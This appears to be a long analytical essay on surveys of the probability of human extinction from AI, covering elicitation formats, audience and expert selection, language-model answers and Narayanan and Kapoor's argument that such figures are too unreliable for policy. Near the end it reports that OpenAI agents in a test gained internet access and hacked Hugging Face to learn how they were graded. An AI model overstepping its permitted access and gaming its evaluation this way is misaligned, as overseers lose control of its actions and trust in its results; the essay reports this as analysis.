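Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 but answers only in whole percentages must choose 0% or 1%. An answer of 0% would mean that extinction is impossible, which this person does not believe, and 1% would overstate their estimate a hundredfold.

Suppose a hundred people all believe the probability is 0.01%, but 60 of them write 0% and 40 write 1%. The mean is 0.4%, forty times what they all believe, and the median is 0%. If eleven more had written 1% instead of 0%, the median would have been 1%. The mean would be right only if exactly one person wrote 1%.

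Rounding tends to raise very low probabilities, because nobody can answer below 0% and many people avoid answering 0%. Grace's reply about whole numbers still holds, since rounding to a whole number cannot turn a tiny estimate into 5%. But people who round to multiples of five must report a belief of 2% as either 0% or 5%.

Decimals help only people who can tell very small probabilities apart. A reader's comment on the Institute's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round, because they so rarely think about events with a probability as low as 0.000001%. If most respondents err in the same direction, taking the median doesn't correct the error.

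An answer of 50% can be misleading because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported in 1999 that there was an excess of 50% answers when people could write any number, and a smaller excess when they used a printed scale from 0 to 100%.

Answers of 50% from respondents who have no idea mostly affect the mean. If nine-tenths of respondents average 5% and the rest write 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 9.5%, almost double what it would be without them. Nobody can tell from a 50% answer alone whether the respondent sees even odds of extinction or has no opinion, so some of the high answers in surveys of AI researchers may not reflect a belief that the risk is high.

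### Listing the causes

People also tend to give a higher total when they estimate a danger one cause at a time. If one group estimates the chance that a house will be damaged next year, and another estimates the separate chances of damage from fire, flood, storm, burglary and anything else, the second group's figures usually add up to more than the first group's estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of probability judgement around this effect in 1994. A list often includes causes people had not considered, and they are reluctant to give a listed cause a probability near zero.

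Rounding makes the effect stronger. Someone who never answers below 1% will give a total of at least 10% to a list of ten separate causes, however unlikely each one is. The AI Impacts question about loss of control drew higher answers than the broader question, which named no cause. This may be a related case, though the loss-of-control question named only one cause.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament show no sign of this inflation. Their medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.46%, less than half their median of 1% for all causes. The comparison is rough, because the three causes leave out natural disasters and separate medians need not add up to the median total, but these forecasters were willing to give estimates far below 1%.

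The same forum comment proposes showing people what their answers imply. Someone who estimates a 1% chance of extinction from all biological causes and a 0.8% chance from natural pandemics would see that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and could then change either estimate.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares analyse the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who took the same survey before and after the event. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, and all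 but one had already heard something of the arguments.

Kestin and Soares used the plain extinction question from AI Impacts and added a sentence: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%) rather than writing a number.

| | Before the event | After the event |
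|---|---|---|
| Range containing the median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the midpoint of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share choosing 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |

Even before the event, the median was about ten times that of the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023. Most of this gap is probably due to who attends a talk with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with identical wording.

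The added clause may also have raised the answers. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded and at 10% if governments intervene, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. This person should answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to the original one.

The answer ranges may also have affected the results. The middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which would suit someone with no idea, and only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in their answer at that point. The analysis counts every answer of "under 5%" as 2.5%, which is 250 times the estimate of someone who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000. The audience, the clause, the format and the year all differed from those of the AI Impacts survey, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

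The change during the event is easier to interpret, because the wording was the same both times. Of the 89 respondents, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Those who moved higher may have found the arguments persuasive, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard the opposite case, so the results don't show whether an hour with a sceptic would have lowered the answers by as much.

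People new to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their answers and none lowered them, and the group's mean rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them. The well-informed forecasters in the Institute's eight-week debate had also changed their answers little. This fits the Institute employee's guess that people with considered views are harder to sway. But these results concern the effect of arguments, and the same people might still be sensitive to the format of the question.

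### Asking language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the plain extinction question. Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and asked for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the AI researchers in 2023.

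As Kauk says, this agreement does not represent 241 independent judgements. The answers probably reflect the training data, including published surveys of experts, and developers' choices in shaping the models' behaviour. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and the models may have drawn on such sources in many more without mentioning them. Kauk warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

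Shared sources greatly reduce what a large sample can add. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is still fewer than ten. The true correlation is unknown, but models trained on much the same text are likely to share many of their errors.

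The latest AI Impacts median is also 10%, but the models did not simply copy it. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, and about half of the models had come out before 5 March. The models may have settled on a value between the older figures that articles often repeat, such as the 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2%.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. This is harder to explain if models simply average published figures. Kauk considers whether better models contain more knowledge of what AI can do, but stresses that the data do not show this. Expensive models may also have been trained on more writing about AI risk, or had different training afterwards. Newer models did not give higher answers than older ones, which is some evidence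 that growing capability does not drive the estimate. To test whether models are repeating published estimates, Kauk suggests training models on data without those estimates and checking whether they still produce the same figure.

Kauk also gave the models more information than the researchers had received. The prompt contained the AI Impacts question word for word, then described four possible causes of the catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that deceive their operators. If models respond to a list of causes as people do, the list would have raised their answers. The prompt also allowed as many decimal places as needed, which should have made small probabilities easier to express. Kauk used only one version of the prompt, so the size of either effect is unknown.

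### Which way the errors run, and which format is best

Rounding, lists of causes and answers of "fifty-fifty" mostly raise the figures, while the reference odds in the public survey lowered them. An example of a common event might well raise them. Since nearly all the published surveys ask for percentages and give no examples, their figures are probably too high for respondents who think the risk is tiny. This conclusion doesn't extend to respondents who answer 20% or 30%, because rounding to a multiple of five changes such an answer very little, and examples of rare events might lower it a great deal or not at all.

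No format is known to produce more accurate probabilities of extinction. Researchers can test formats only on events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described one such experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats gave more accurate answers for low probabilities than others. But only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger said the team did not yet know what works well. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as a topic for future research.

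Some changes to the question would be sensible to test. The forum comment on the Institute's plans suggests asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure within it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a probability in several formats at once. A survey could adapt this by telling someone who answers 2% that this equals 1 in 50 and asking whether they stand by their answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists finer scales among the ways to make forecasts of political events more accurate, which is a reason to avoid broad ranges like those at Harvard.

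A question format that works well for lightning may still fail for extinction, because lightning has a base rate that a well-designed question can help people estimate more closely. Karger hopes to address part of this problem with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, for which the past record is less relevant but still useful.

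## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

At a 2026 meeting for people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for much the same outcome, and superforecasters in 2022 gave less than 1% for extinction from AI. The choice of experts may therefore affect the result more than the wording does, though nobody knows how much giving experts reference odds would change their answers.

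People who work on AI safety know the arguments that AI is dangerous better than most AI researchers do. Many also chose the work because those arguments had convinced them, so their high estimates may reflect what they have learned or who enters the field.

### Two questions in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people, about 38%, replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

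The medians were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent gave about 2% to both, while another gave 98% and 96%.

Neither question mentions extinction. One respondent pointed out that even a wonderful future would count as the outcome described if it could have been far better. Bensinger later said that he would call the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential an existential catastrophe, whereas some readers thought that most of it would have to be lost. Answers to the first question also depend on how much respondents think research could achieve. One person answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

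In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers. Astral Codex Ten describes them as people who worked in AI safety and governance, not a sample of AI experts in general. The 75 who replied gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The question also covered the misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question, but they were lower.

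The two surveys went to overlapping organisations less than a year apart. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey by Carlier and colleagues. Their mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%. Without MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer, the median on that question is still 26%. The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys, because Carlier and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

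Bensinger had expected even more concern than he found. He had estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that category did.

### The 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or higher. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer AI researchers gave to the plain extinction question in 2023.

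| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Future worth drastically less, too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Future worth drastically less, AI not doing what was intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |

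The summit question did not name AI as the cause. One attendee thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of the probability on events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. These comments make the 25% hard to compare with a forecast that AI will kill everyone.

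The sample is also narrow. An online commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of that circle, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. An organiser agreed that the event selected for such views, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

Selection alone could produce figures like these. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents to the extinction questions answered 10% or higher, and 26% answered 25% or higher. Suppose a group recruited its members at random from that 51% and did not change their views. About half of its members (26 out of every 51) would answer 25% or higher, so the group's median would be about 25%. Its mean would be between 31% and 36% if the other 49% of respondents averaged between 0% and 5%.

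The summit's median was 25% and its mean was 34%. A match this close must be partly luck, because the questions differ and at least one attendee answered below 10%. Still, the summit's figures can be explained without assuming that specialists know anything other AI researchers don't.

### What general researchers know about the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the reasons for the disagreement but did not ask respondents for a probability of extinction. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he took part in. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%.

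Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Safety concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI pursue what people want) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
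| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

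He found two groups of beliefs that tended to go together. The first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", includes the beliefs that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", includes the beliefs that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The groups reflect correlations between answers, so individual respondents need not fit either one. At least a fifth of the sample seems to have held beliefs from both, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

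| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

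The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests, based on these results, that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

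The link is weak, though. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The safety researchers may also partly explain the 15% figure. Their average of 1.29 is too low for any of the seven to have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", then a little over 20% of the others who knew it agreed. That is still about half the 41%, but it is based on fewer than twenty people.

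The questions also tested vocabulary more than understanding. Although 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Academics agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers did, but the two groups differed far more over whether people could turn such a system off.

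Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. If the first correlation shows that reading about AI safety would make sceptics worry more, this one should show that learning more about how AI works would make worried people worry less. Field does not draw that conclusion. He attributes the gap to these respondents' concern with future systems rather than the failures of existing ones.

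### Learning or selection

Field's correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned learn the arguments. It could also come from a third factor, such as having friends in AI safety who pass on both the vocabulary and their worries.

Field partly tested the first explanation. He randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, and each spent less than five minutes reading.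 The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it is weak evidence of how months of study would affect concern.

Long conversations may do more to change researchers' views. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. Gates presented each with two standard arguments about the danger from AI. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Roughly half of the researchers who had not heard of AI alignment, 30 people, accepted that argument at some point in the conversation. Those who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept it. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up question said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

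So exposure to the case changes some minds, at least when a committed advocate presents it in person. But people can accept that a failure would be dangerous and still put the chance of extinction far below 25%. The Gates study also had no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be in either direction.

The results from the Harvard audience are mixed on whether learning the arguments raises concern. Newcomers raised their estimates the most, which is consistent with this idea. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that people who had heard more of the arguments did not start with significantly higher estimates, which suggests that learning does not reliably raise concern. However, newcomers who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could hide a real difference. By the end, the people who had known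 least tended to give the highest estimates, and their confidence had risen the most.

The sceptics' median estimate hardly moved during the eight-week debate of 2023. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that informed people become worried, though the organisers had picked these participants for their scepticism.

AI researchers who had thought more about the risks also gave higher figures, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which caused which. But elsewhere in the paper they treat the pattern as a sign that their respondents would probably not give radically lower figures after seeing examples of rare events. That inference holds only if thinking about the risks raised the figures. If worried people simply think about AI more, the pattern is no evidence of how the other respondents would react to the examples.

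### A study that could separate them

To separate learning from selection, researchers could recruit AI scientists who know little about safety, record their probabilities, and randomly assign them to three groups so that participants do not choose what they study. One group would be paid to study the case for the danger for several weeks, a second would spend as long on an unrelated topic, and a third would study the best sceptical arguments. The first group's figures should rise compared with the second's if learning raises concern, but not if selection explains the whole correlation. The third group would help distinguish the effect of learning about the subject from the effect of hearing one side of it. The researchers should ask everyone again months later, including people who gave up on the reading.

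Such a study would have to be large. Answers to the plain extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / d²

people. For a difference of 5 points, that is about 330 in each group. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut this to about 170.

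A cheaper method would be to ask new doctoral students to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, and to repeat the question over several years. Selection would explain at least part of the specialists' high figures if the students who later went into AI safety had been unusually worried from the start. If their estimates had begun close to everyone else's and risen only after they entered the field, learning would be a more likely explanation, although colleagues' opinions could have the same effect.

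Neither study could show whether the concern is justified, because people can learn bad arguments too.

### Which experts to ask

Specialists in AI safety know the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, but many entered the field because they found those arguments convincing. Surveying general AI researchers reduces this selection effect but includes many people who have barely considered the question.

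Both problems make an answer less informative. An opinion is evidence of danger to the extent that

P(the expert gives this answer | AI is dangerous) / P(the expert gives this answer | AI is not dangerous)

is greater than 1. In the imaginary club that admits only worried people, the median will be high whether AI is dangerous or not, so the ratio is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for a researcher who has never thought about the subject and writes 5% because it sounds suitably small.

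Selection also affects general AI researchers. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could lower these researchers' estimates, presumably because people who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to choose to build it. The same may be true of company employees who publish their own figures.

Some sceptics are also informed. Gates's interviewees often gave reasons for rejecting the arguments, such as that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release. Specialists may have good replies, but these are disagreements about how engineering works, and general researchers have relevant experience of that.

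Opinion also varies among people who know the subject well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people, most of them academics or current or former researchers at frontier developers. They asked about the possibility that AI will build successively better AI until the process no longer needs people. The academics were more sceptical of such explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers were. The sample is small, and ten interviewees were recruited through personal contacts or recommendations, but the split is unlikely to be due to ignorance of the idea.

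The share of people who become convinced when they examine the arguments would be more informative than the average estimate of those who are already convinced. Gates's interviews provide the closest evidence for AI researchers. About half of the newcomers accepted one argument, but interviewees were not asked for a probability of extinction. Participants in the eight-week debate were asked for one, but they had been chosen for their existing views. No large group of AI researchers has yet been assigned to study the arguments and then surveyed on the probability of extinction.

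## The argument that the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI reliably enough to guide policy. If they are right, it matters little which experts a government asks. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

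### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, which it can only do if the forecaster has explained it first. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because everyone else is free to ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

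Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a rule would burden the people and companies who benefit from these models to guard against a risk that many of them don't believe in.

Applied strictly, the principle would prevent governments from doing much, because reasonable people dispute most forecasts about the economy or the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it less strictly. They think it matters less whether every reasonable person would accept a forecast when the stakes of the policy are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption.

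According to this argument, a forecaster can convince a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to similar past events, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgement.

### Precedents and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change it by only about 20%. Similar cases are harder to identify for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

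People have estimated the probability of extinction from AI using precedents such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that these forecasts differ from others only in degree. The difference is large, though. Different combinations of precedents gave Freitas Groff starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700.

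A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but the brain's computing power is uncertain, and the method does not address loss of control.

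Some forecasters divide the problem into steps instead. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* updates an estimate from an earlier post by the same author, which assigned probabilities to 11 claims and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high, adjusted for biases and omitted factors, and arrived at 3.38%. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. The calculation made the reasoning easier to inspect, but the author reduced the result to about one-eleventh because it felt wrong, so the two decimal places do not reflect real precision.

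The total for a long chain is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If catastrophe requires eleven things to go wrong, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have, the total is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. At 80% each, the total is 9%, and at 70% it is 2%, though few people could defend choosing 80% over 70% for a single step.

### Judgement without a method

Without precedents or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and use the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament as evidence. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave answers indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. The figures differ by at least a factor of 100. The participants' written explanations also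 contained little quantitative modelling, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the participants' hunches were no more credible than anyone else's. That goes further than the evidence. With a spread this wide, most of the forecasts must be far from the truth, but some participants could still have had better reasons than others. It is hard for a government to know which ones, and the usual method is to look at how accurate their past forecasts were.

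### Why scores do not identify the better forecaster

Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 independent dangers, such as the collapse of particular dams next year. One gives each danger a probability of 1% and the other gives each 0.1%, so the expected number of events is 1 for the first forecaster and 0.1 for the second.

One forecaster might give each of 100 independent dangers a 1% chance of happening within a year, and another might give each a 0.1% chance. If the first is right, the chance that none happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the second is right, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A year in which none happened would surprise neither forecaster, and would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 2.5. To favour it by a factor of 20, about 330 dangers would have to pass without any happening.

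Scores on ordinary questions can easily outweigh a difference of this kind. If none of the 100 dangers happens, the first forecaster's Brier penalties total 0.01 and the second's total 0.0001. On a single question about an election, someone who gives the winner 60% instead of 70% adds 0.07 to their penalty, about seven times the difference on all 100 dangers. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still have the best overall record.

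Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G does the same except that G never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, each would need to make on the order of a trillion.

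These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events happen swamps the small difference in skill. In a tournament both would answer the same questions. Their scores would then differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and luck on all the other questions would cancel out. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01, and suppose that the tournament asks only about events with true probabilities below ε. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage per question is about ε/4, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε/4. The number of questions needed is therefore about

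n = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080.

The Brier score gives a similar number. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable", since an organiser with enough time could detect it using about a thousand well-chosen questions.

Extinction provides no scored trials from which anyone can learn. A government would need some reason to think that skill on questions about dams carries over to forecasting extinction, and the 2022 tournament did not provide one.

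Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a person who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with a wide range of estimates does best by reporting a figure towards the upper end. For example, a forecaster who considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%.

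This is a poor argument that the figures are inflated. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% makes the overall probability at least 3.3%, and the mean is the right number to use in a decision. They have better reasons for suspecting inflation, such as that worried people are more likely to go into AI safety and forecasting. They don't discuss possible reasons for underestimation because they think the people who call for restrictions bear the burden of proof.

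### Pseudo-quantification

Narayanan and Kapoor use "pseudo-quantification" to mean stating a guess as a number so that it looks like the product of a method. People are used to probabilities that come from data, and tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is given as a number than when it is described in words. According to the essay, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears, so the numbers add authority without adding information.

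The argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people outside AI labs understand such figures differently from people inside them. In a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside compare it with the risk from a plane or a drug, where almost nobody would accept 10%.

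Several commentators have made similar complaints. In *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, calls forecasts of extinction from AI "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (Talking Points Memo) describes people in the industry assigning probabilities without a framework for doing so. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal), two longtime critics of environmental alarm ask for the pathways and assumptions behind the numbers.

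Vermeer and his colleagues based their conclusion on a study of possible pathways to extinction, through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each would require human action and that anyone attempting to cause extinction would face major obstacles, but they still wrote that the threats "cannot be ruled out". Policymakers can use an analysis like this to see where the obstacles are and which ones to strengthen, which they can't do with a 10% estimate alone.

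Numbers are at least less ambiguous than words. "A serious risk" might mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another, but a forecaster who writes 1% clearly doesn't mean 40%. The harm comes from treating the number as a measurement when the forecaster would just as readily have written half or twice as much.

### The restatement of September 2026

In September 2026, with p(doom) in the news, Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They consider the latest estimates no more rigorous than those from 2024.

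Narayanan and Kapoor use the preface mostly to limit their claim. They do not think that forecasters intend to mislead, and they approve of quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he considers extremely valuable. Both writers want policymakers to understand that, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, probabilities of extinction from AI do not come from a validated model.

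Their views on AI safety had changed more. Earlier that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

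They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against such incidents, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they also think the incidents support their view that dangers will appear gradually, because the agents attracted wide publicity while still far from causing serious harm.

None of these changes required an estimate of the probability of extinction. The incidents had already happened, and a person has good reason to want better control of AI agents whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.01% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments can make policies of this kind without the number.

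### Unique events

A common defence of p(doom) is that unique events can have probabilities. Every presidential election is unique, yet a bookmaker can offer sensible odds on it. Scott Alexander has made a similar argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They say that their objection is empirical and that better methods could in theory overcome it. The defence therefore answers anyone who thinks a probability of extinction is meaningless, but it does not refute the essay's conclusion about policy. A person can meaningfully believe that the probability is 10% and still have no reasons that would justify imposing burdens on somebody who disagrees.

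### A decision implies a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose it could spend $50 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and that it values each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million. If p is the risk without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

0.5 × p × $8,000 trillion > $50 billion,

or when p is greater than about 1 in 80,000. A government that accepts all the other figures and declines the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Katja Grace made a similar point when she said that guessing is unavoidable.

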